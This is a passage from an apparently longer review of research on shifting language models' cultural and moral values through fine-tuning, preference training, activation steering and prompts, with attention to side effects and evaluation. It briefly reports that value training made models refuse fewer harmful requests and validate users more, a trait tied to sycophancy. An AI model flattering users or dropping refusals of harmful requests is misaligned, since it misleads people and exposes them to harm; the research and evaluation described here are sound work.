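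The type of test may also explain why SFT did well here and badly on CARE. This test only asks for one of three verdicts, so it would not detect whether a model's longer answers had become worse. CARE scores whole answers, and imitating its small set of reference answers (644 to 1,513 training questions per language) may have damaged the models' writing. SFT may therefore be good at changing ratings and short choices but riskier for open advice.

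Conformity was an exception even for SFT. The models learned to rate it lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that 75% of the statements about conformity used words of restraint, such as "follow" and "obey", and 20% used words of action, such as "choose" and "support". When they had GPT-4o rewrite these statements in more active terms, the score rose from −3.6 to +3.6 in Falcon, from −2.4 to +2.8 in LLaMA and from −3.0 to +2.0 in Qwen. Rewriting the statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism using words of restraint weakened their effects.

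The same problem could affect preference pairs about duty. An answer that says rules are important may teach a model less than one that describes what a dutiful person does when a project is late. Raising a value's rating was also harder than lowering it. When the researchers trained the models to give a value the highest rating, the average shifts were only 0.6 to 3.6 points, probably because the models already rated most values highly.

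### The risk of training only on differences

Since most pairs of English and Chinese answers express similar values, a developer may want to train only on pairs whose answers express different values. Experiments with reward models suggest that this kind of selection can be taken too far. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models to predict which answers people in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada prefer. A developer could use such a model for reinforcement learning, or to pick the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

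A general reward model correctly predicted 58.6% of each country's preferences on average. Further training on all of a country's pairs raised this to 62.1%, but training only on the pairs where people disagreed with the general model lowered it to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. On the preferences distinctive of a country, however, training only on the disagreements gave 63.0% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for training on all the pairs. The model trained on the disagreements had learned what set a country apart but lost much of what its people share with everyone else.

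The remedy was to keep the filter but give less weight to the strongest disagreements. The weight of a pair is

weight = min(exp[(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T], 1)

where r is the general model's score and T controls how sharply the weight falls. With T = 1, a pair counts 37% as much as normal if the general model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, and 5% as much if it scores it 3 points higher. After some tuning, this method reached 63.4% accuracy on all preferences with between a third and a half of the data. But its accuracy on the distinctive preferences fell to 28.7%, almost as low as training on all the pairs.

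Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the cause of the strong disagreement. It may come from careless raters, in which case giving it less weight removes errors. It may also mark the questions on which a country's values differ most, in which case the method removes what cultural steering is supposed to teach. Oh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and accuracy scores alone don't show which is correct. A more cautious approach would be to keep the pairs that clearly disagree, add some on which both cultures agree, and have native speakers check the most extreme cases.

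Correcting a model's answers for one group can also leave another group worst served. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned adapters on the five types that each model imitated worst, using fewer than 1,200 training pairs. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, this reduced the measured bias by 16.8%, and all five types improved. But the types it imitated worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training redistributed the bias instead of removing it, which an evaluation of only the five trained types would have missed.

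### Steering without changing the weights

Xu and colleagues used activation steering to increase four models' support for the official list of Chinese Social Values. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese and translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic. In each language, they used 12,000 dilemmas to calculate the steering vectors and 2,400 to test them.

For each value, the method records the model's internal states for options that uphold the value and for options that sacrifice it. At each layer of the model, it subtracts the average of one group from the average of the other and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, v. While the model runs, the program changes the internal state h to

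h + αv

where α sets the strength. It does this only in the layers where the two groups differ most, and only if h already points in a direction similar to v. This last condition should prevent the vector from affecting prompts that have nothing to do with the value.

The researchers tested all four models in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. The models' ratings of the options that upheld a value rose in all 16 combinations, by 5.87 points on average. Two large gains account for 40% of the total: 19.85 points for Mistral-7B in Chinese and 18.12 for LLaMA-8B in Russian. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the four, gained only 1.26 points on average. For Qwen3-8B, the probability of choosing the option that upheld the value rose from about 62% to between 68% and 71%, depending on the language. (The caption of the table with these last figures calls them ratings, but the text treats them as choices.)

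Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas also raised support in the other five languages. This suggests that the models represent these choices in partly similar ways across languages, so a developer might be able to calculate a vector in one language and use it in another without translating any training answers.

However, the vectors may not represent anything specifically Chinese. The other option in each dilemma serves short-term or personal gain, so a vector that made a model less selfish in general would also raise support for integrity, justice and friendliness. Xu and colleagues describe the option that upholds the value as option A. If that option was always labelled A, a vector that made the letter A more likely would also increase the share of choices that uphold the value, though it would not explain the higher ratings.

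They did not compare their method with SFT or DPO. Activation steering worked much better here than in the study by Nie and colleagues. A likely reason is that the training and test material were more alike. This team calculated its vectors from dilemmas and tested them mainly on similar dilemmas, while Nie and colleagues calculated theirs from survey statements and tested them on Reddit posts. Xu and colleagues did find improvements in free answers on a separate Chinese safety test, but it measured whether answers were harmless.

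Prompts require even less preparation. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They measured how far each model was from each country's people on the map, with and without the sentence "You are a citizen of [country]" in the prompt. They also used an optimisation program to search for a better instruction, and tested it on countries the program had not used.

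| Model | No country | One-sentence country prompt | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

A one-sentence prompt reduced the average distance by between 29% and 56%, and the optimised prompts reduced it further for four of the five models. These models are much larger than those in most DPO experiments, and a 7-billion-parameter model may contain less information about distant countries. The optimisation program used the same ten questions as the test, so its prompts may not improve answers to other questions.

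The map position is also a narrow measure. Eren and colleagues used only English and short answers, and they note that a smaller distance on the map does not necessarily lead to culturally appropriate behaviour in conversation. Role-play prompts had a weak effect on the CARE questions, which supports this caution.

### Choosing a method

No study has compared all these methods on the same advice questions, so the effect sizes in the table below are not on a common scale. A prompt is the obvious first choice for a user who wants answers from another cultural perspective, because it takes almost no effort. Training makes more sense when a developer wants to change the model's default without relying on users to add a prompt. If the developer trains an adapter, they can remove it later to get the original model back. If they have merged the changes into the weights, they need a copy of the original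 to restore it exactly.

| Method | Data needed | Size of the shift | Persistence | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country prompt | None, or survey results for optimising the wording | 29% to 56% closer to survey positions (Eren and colleagues) | While the prompt is present | Delete the prompt |
| Activation steering | Contrasting answers, such as 12,000 dilemmas | 6 to 9 points in Qwen3-8B's choices (Xu and colleagues), but almost none on average in moral verdicts (Nie and colleagues) | While the program adds the vector | Stop adding the vector |
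| SFT | Example answers or survey ratings | 5 to 19 points in moral verdicts (Nie and colleagues) | Stays in the trained weights | Remove the adapter or restore the original weights |
| DPO | Preference pairs, from about 84 for a visible effect | Almost every preference between two given actions (Leteno and colleagues), but little or none in moral verdicts (Nie and colleagues) | Stays in the trained weights | Remove the adapter or restore the original weights |

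## Side effects of shifting a model's values

DPO changes weights that a model also uses for arithmetic, refusals and every language it writes. It compares the model with the frozen reference copy only on the answers in the training pairs. If those pairs contain only questions about values, the loss does not directly penalise changes in the model's other behaviour. Developers therefore need separate tests to find side effects.

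### General ability

The usual check for side effects is MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Leteno and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B before and after DPO on 8,400 pairs of moral and immoral actions. The original model scored 58.68%. The four trained versions, one for each language and direction of training, scored between 58.08% and 59.18%, and none lost more than 1.6 points in any group of subjects. After training, Mistral could favour immoral actions in almost every story and still answer factual questions about as well as before.

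In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to strengthen 15 values, one at a time, in eight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed.

Activation steering can harm a model's other abilities more, depending on the method. When Xu and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward the official Chinese values, their own method lowered its MMLU score by 0.28 points in science and technology and by 0.49 in the humanities. Of the three other steering methods they tried, one lowered the score by 6.8 points in the humanities, and the other two lowered it by about 5 points in science and technology but only 1.5 in the humanities.

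The researchers suggest that humanities questions are closer to social and cultural values. The link may be simpler, because the humanities part of MMLU includes questions about what is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. A model steered toward another culture could lose points on these questions without losing any ability, so a developer should score them separately.

Multiple-choice tests also miss damage to a model's writing, such as the clumsy English that Phi-2 produced after 3,000 steps. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO to make six models write less toxic text, and measured both multiple-choice scores and writing quality. In BLOOM-7.1B, the only model checked for general ability, no score on three tests in four languages fell by more than 0.07 points. But many of the original scores were below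 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall.

The text became less fluent and less varied. Perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a separate model to predict, rose in all six cases, including from 16.3 to 19.9 for Llama 3 8B. Variety fell most in Aya-23 8B, where the proportion of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.78 to 0.66. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent.

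To catch this kind of damage, evaluators need to sample several long answers to each question and measure their perplexity and variety. Perplexity also rises for merely unusual text, so a person should read some of the answers.

### Other values

Most answers express more than one value. Advice to work late for the sake of the team puts duty first, but it may also favour conformity and achievement and give less weight to pleasure. DPO raises the probability of the whole answer, so it can shift all of these values at once. Schwartz's circle of values predicts which ones should move together.

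Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a way to measure this. Their dataset contains 29,568 items, each of which combines an everyday scenario with an action that supports or violates one of 56 specific values. These belong to Schwartz's ten broader ones. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after training, and the researchers convert its ratings into a score for each value between −1 and 1. The gain is the average change in the target value. For any other value w, they calculate

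deviation of w = average change in w / |gain in the target value|

Suppose training raises the security score by 0.2 and lowers the stimulation score by 0.1. The deviation of stimulation is then −0.1/0.2 = −0.5, meaning that stimulation falls by half a point for every point that security rises.

The tax itself measures something else: whether two values change together from one scenario to the next. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation between the changes across scenarios. They then combine the correlations into

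tax = √(sum of squared correlations / number of values)

The reported scores are possible only if this sum leaves out each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. With ten values, the tax is then three times the size of a typical correlation.

Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power and tested it at six points during training. The table shows the results at three of those points.

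| Checkpoint | DPO gain | DPO tax | SFT gain | SFT tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

DPO achieved nearly all of its gain by checkpoint 120. Further training added almost nothing to the target value but raised the tax, which is a reason to stop early. Chen and Shen write that SFT reached the higher gain, but their figures show the opposite. Even the highest tax, 0.158, corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.05, so the values moved together weakly in this experiment.

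When the researchers steered four models with prompts instead, conformity, tradition and security were often among the values with the highest tax. Steering toward another culture's answers is likely to involve these same values. A developer who wants more respect for tradition should therefore measure all ten values and report the average change in each as well as the tax, which doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

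### Refusals, flattery and human-like language

Arora and colleagues looked for changes in how models treat users. They built their training pairs from four existing preference datasets. They used a language model to list the values expressed in each answer, then kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They labelled that answer as chosen, even if the original dataset had marked it as rejected.

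Training a model to express one value often strengthened related values too. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and models trained for justice also expressed fairness. The training also changed how often models refused a set of 500 harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more of them than the original models did, while models trained for deception or violence refused fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for deception or violence.

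Training for any of the 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate users more. Models trained for humour were also more likely to claim to have a body. The researchers connect the validation to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. However, a model can acknowledge someone's feelings and still correct their mistake. A direct test of sycophancy would include a false claim in the user's message and check whether the model accepts it.

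DPO may not have caused most of these changes. The tests of refusals and human-like language used models trained with DPO and given a system prompt asking for the target value. The table shows how often three of the models expressed the target value under each condition, averaged over the 15 values.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
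| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo-2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In the instruction-tuned models, the prompt produced most of the shift in expressed values, and DPO alone produced very little. The side effects in those models may therefore also come mainly from the prompt. Running the same tests on models with DPO and no prompt would show whether they do.

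The main concern with cultural steering is refusals, since a model that refuses more often in English than in Chinese could learn to refuse less. A developer should count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before and after training, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test that used only harmful requests.

### The ability to take another view

A model that recommends overtime by default can still help someone who puts free time first, if it changes its advice when they ask. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training on one side of a question damages this ability. The paper distinguishes *default collapse*, in which a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one view, from *steerability loss*, in which the model also stops following instructions to take the other view.

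The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions. Each offers two actions that represent opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. For each dimension, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one toward each end. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions toward both ends.

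The clearest figures are for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After three passes through the training questions, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on almost every new question. The share of questions on which it could be steered fell from 88% to 0.9%, and was just as low for questions about work and family, which the training had not covered.

The researchers tested DPO on the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini. Default collapse was nearly complete at every β from 0.05 to 2, but more than 80% of questions remained steerable at a β of 2, compared with fewer than 25% at 0.05. (The paper gives the inverse of the usual β, converted back here.) Steering experiments have often used a β of 0.1 or 0.01. They may not have caused the same damage, because their learning rates and training lengths differ, but there is good reason to check for it.

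The trained models also had trouble recognising the view they had been trained against. The researchers described one end of a dimension and asked which of the two actions matched it. Llama's success rate at both ends fell from 76% to 11% during SFT. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so the model rarely identified the right answer and then didn't give it.

These results probably exaggerate the loss for ordinary advice. The model had to choose between two options in both training and testing, so it may have learned to pick one kind of option regardless of the question. The loss was smaller when Llama answered in its own words. Its score for following instructions toward the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side. The new default still carried over to free answers,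 whose score moved from 4.00 to 6.09 in the trained direction.

A second round of training largely repaired the damage. After SFT, the researchers trained the Llama models only on recognition questions for both ends. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Part of the improvement may be due to the similar wording of recognition and steering prompts. The researchers did not try the repair after DPO. Still, a developer may be able to change a model's default without removing its ability to argue the other side.

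Disagreement in the training data offers limited protection, because preference training amplifies majorities. In reinforcement learning experiments under the strongest pressure, the trained side became the default on 92% of questions when all the labels agreed, 93% when a quarter of them favoured the other side, and 70% when the split was 55 to 45.

Dierking and colleagues therefore propose adding a target to reinforcement learning for how often each view should appear. If p is a view's share after ordinary training and q is its target share, the ideal new share is proportional to

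p^(1−α) × q^α

where α rises from 0 to 1 as the target gains influence. Suppose ordinary training would make 99% of answers put duty first, and the target is 60%. With α = 0.5, the share only falls to 92%. With α = 0.9, it falls to 70%. The researchers tried a practical version in two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It moved the spread of views on one dimension closer to the target while the model learned to favour one side of another.

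### Spread to other languages

Training in one language can change a model's answers in others because the languages share some of the same neurons. A neuron responds when the text so far matches a certain pattern. It then adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes some words more probable. A layer's total contribution is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds and vⱼ is the vector it adds. If a neuron responds to the same idea in English and Chinese, and its vector favours related words in both, English training that weakens its response will also change the Chinese answers.

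In a 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues found that using DPO to reduce toxic text in English also reduced it in other languages. They trained only on English, with 24,576 preference pairs, and tested 17 languages, sampling 25 continuations for each prompt. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average. The same neurons responded to toxic prompts in several languages, and DPO had reduced their activity.

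The effect was weaker in larger models, probably because the researchers trained adapters with less than 2% of the weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 8B. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Training reduced toxicity most in languages where the model was best at matching English sentences with their translations.

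Toxicity may be an easy case for transfer across languages, since insults and threats have close equivalents in most of them. Li and colleagues note that earlier research found only limited transfer when models learned to refuse malicious instructions.

In an older study of values, *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) found a less orderly pattern. They did not use DPO, but continued the ordinary training of mT5, a small multilingual model, on 2,000 sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They then tested it in 13 languages with 237 items based on the World Values Survey. Training on Bible or Quran texts changed between 9% and 43% of its answers, depending on the languages. Training on news and Wikipedia articles, which contain much less moral teaching, still changed between 7% and 35%.

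Choenni and colleagues found that only 14% of the changes in the model's answers were specific to one training language. Which answers changed depended mostly on the test language, so the model was not simply absorbing Korean values from Korean text. Training on a single language also made the model's answers in different languages more alike. Training on all four languages together kept more of the differences between real countries. For DPO, this suggests adding preference pairs in other languages with the model's existing answers as the preferred ones, though they did not test that.

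Xu and colleagues successfully reused their Chinese vectors in other languages, which suggests more regular sharing between languages in newer models. However, a change to the weights may not spread in the same way.

### Japanese models and English preferences

*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) separates the effects of whose judgements a model learns from and which language they are in. It uses two datasets of short moral judgements, one from people in Japan and the other from people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai translated each dataset into the other's language and used DPO to train three Japanese models on the four versions. The table shows how accurately two of the models predicted the original judgements in each dataset.

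| Training data | CALM2, Japanese test | CALM2, English test | Swallow, Japanese test | Swallow, English test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.754 | 0.568 | 0.589 |
| Japanese judgements, in Japanese | 0.784 | 0.466 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| Japanese judgements, in English | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.687 |
| Western judgements, in Japanese | 0.491 | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.670 |
| Western judgements, in English | 0.534 | 0.783 | 0.708 | 0.661 |

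On the Japanese test, the source of the judgements mattered more than their language. All three models did better after training on Japanese judgements written in English than after training on Western judgements written in Japanese.

CALM2's accuracy on the English test fell from 0.754 to 0.466 after training on Japanese judgements in Japanese. A loss of skill in English is the more likely cause, though the fall could easily be misread as a move away from Western morality. Training on the same judgements in English raised accuracy slightly, so the Japanese views alone cannot explain the fall. Swallow, which is based on the mostly English Llama 2, improved on the English test after the same Japanese training.

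Jinnai also tested the more common practice of aligning a model with general English-language data. The prompts were English questions from real users, translated into Japanese, and CALM2 wrote two answers to each. A reward model then picked the better answer. Only about 0.4% of the messages in that reward model's own training data were in Japanese. DPO on these pairs raised CALM2's accuracy on the Japanese test to 0.721, closer to the 0.784 it reached with Japanese judgements than to where it started. Its accuracy on the English test fell to 0.612. (Jinnai's conclusion describes an improvement on both tests, but the paper's table shows this fall.)

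Training on mostly foreign preferences therefore did not move the model away from Japanese judgements overall. Part of the gain may reflect better instruction-following, as CALM2's average score on a Japanese chat test also rose from 6.1 to 6.7. This training did not reproduce every Japanese judgement, however. The Japanese annotators considered the statement "I'm addicted to gambling" morally wrong, and the model trained on Japanese judgements gave the same judgement, but the model trained on general preferences replied that it could not tell.

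A developer who tests a model's values in a language also needs to test how well the model understands that language. Otherwise, a model that has become worse at English may appear to have changed its values.

### Traits that nobody meant to train

Preference data may also reflect traits of the people who supplied it. An American who compares two replies about cooking may favour a style that is common in American writing, and a model trained on such preferences could in theory pick up other American habits or opinions too. One group of researchers looked for this effect and found little sign of it.

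In one study, researchers used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 600 preference pairs each. The preferences came from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and only from conversations in which nobody had asked them to discuss values or controversial subjects.

In 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts, the American and British models differed reliably on three of 22 style features. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were small, and chance alone would produce about one such difference among 22 features. A classifier did no better than guessing at telling the two models apart. It was right 52.7% of the time, with results between 46% and 61% in different parts of the data.

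All four models then answered survey questions on unrelated subjects, and their answers were compared with those of people in each country. No model was reliably closer to its own country. All four were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The American model matched Americans better than it matched the other countries on average, by 0.022, but that reflects a leaning all four models shared.

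A null result from a model with half a billion parameters, trained on 600 pairs, does not rule out the effect in larger models. Pairs for cultural steering can also carry stronger signals than these did, such as traces of translation. The control proposed earlier for Phi-2, a copy trained on pairs whose two answers give the same advice, would also work here. If that copy also changes its style or its opinions on unrelated subjects, the difference in advice is not the cause.

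### Tests before and after training

A minimum set of tests would cover each of these side effects. Each test has to be run on both the starting model and the trained one. The last column lists experiments on moral or cultural steering that ran at least part of the test.

| Test | Problem it can reveal | Experiments that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding, with moral questions scored separately | Lost ability | Leteno and colleagues (knowledge); Xu and colleagues (knowledge and mathematics) |
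| Fluency and variety of long answers | Clumsy or repetitive writing | Xu and colleagues (variety) |
| All ten Schwartz values | Unwanted shifts in other values | Chen and Shen |
| Harmful requests, harmless requests and false claims by users | Changed refusals, sycophancy | Xu and colleagues (harmlessness) |
| Instructions to take each side, in choices and free answers | Steerability loss | Dierking and colleagues |
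| Values and comprehension in the source language, the target language and a third | Spread to other languages, lost language skill | Xu and colleagues (values in six languages); Jinnai (moral judgements in two) |
| Style, facts and opinions on unrelated subjects, compared with a control copy | Unintended traits | Manev (unrelated facts, without a control copy) |

Xu and colleagues partially ran four of these tests, more than anyone else in the table. However, they used activation steering, so their results cannot show what DPO would do to the same models. The Phi-2 experiment used DPO but did not include even the first test in the table.
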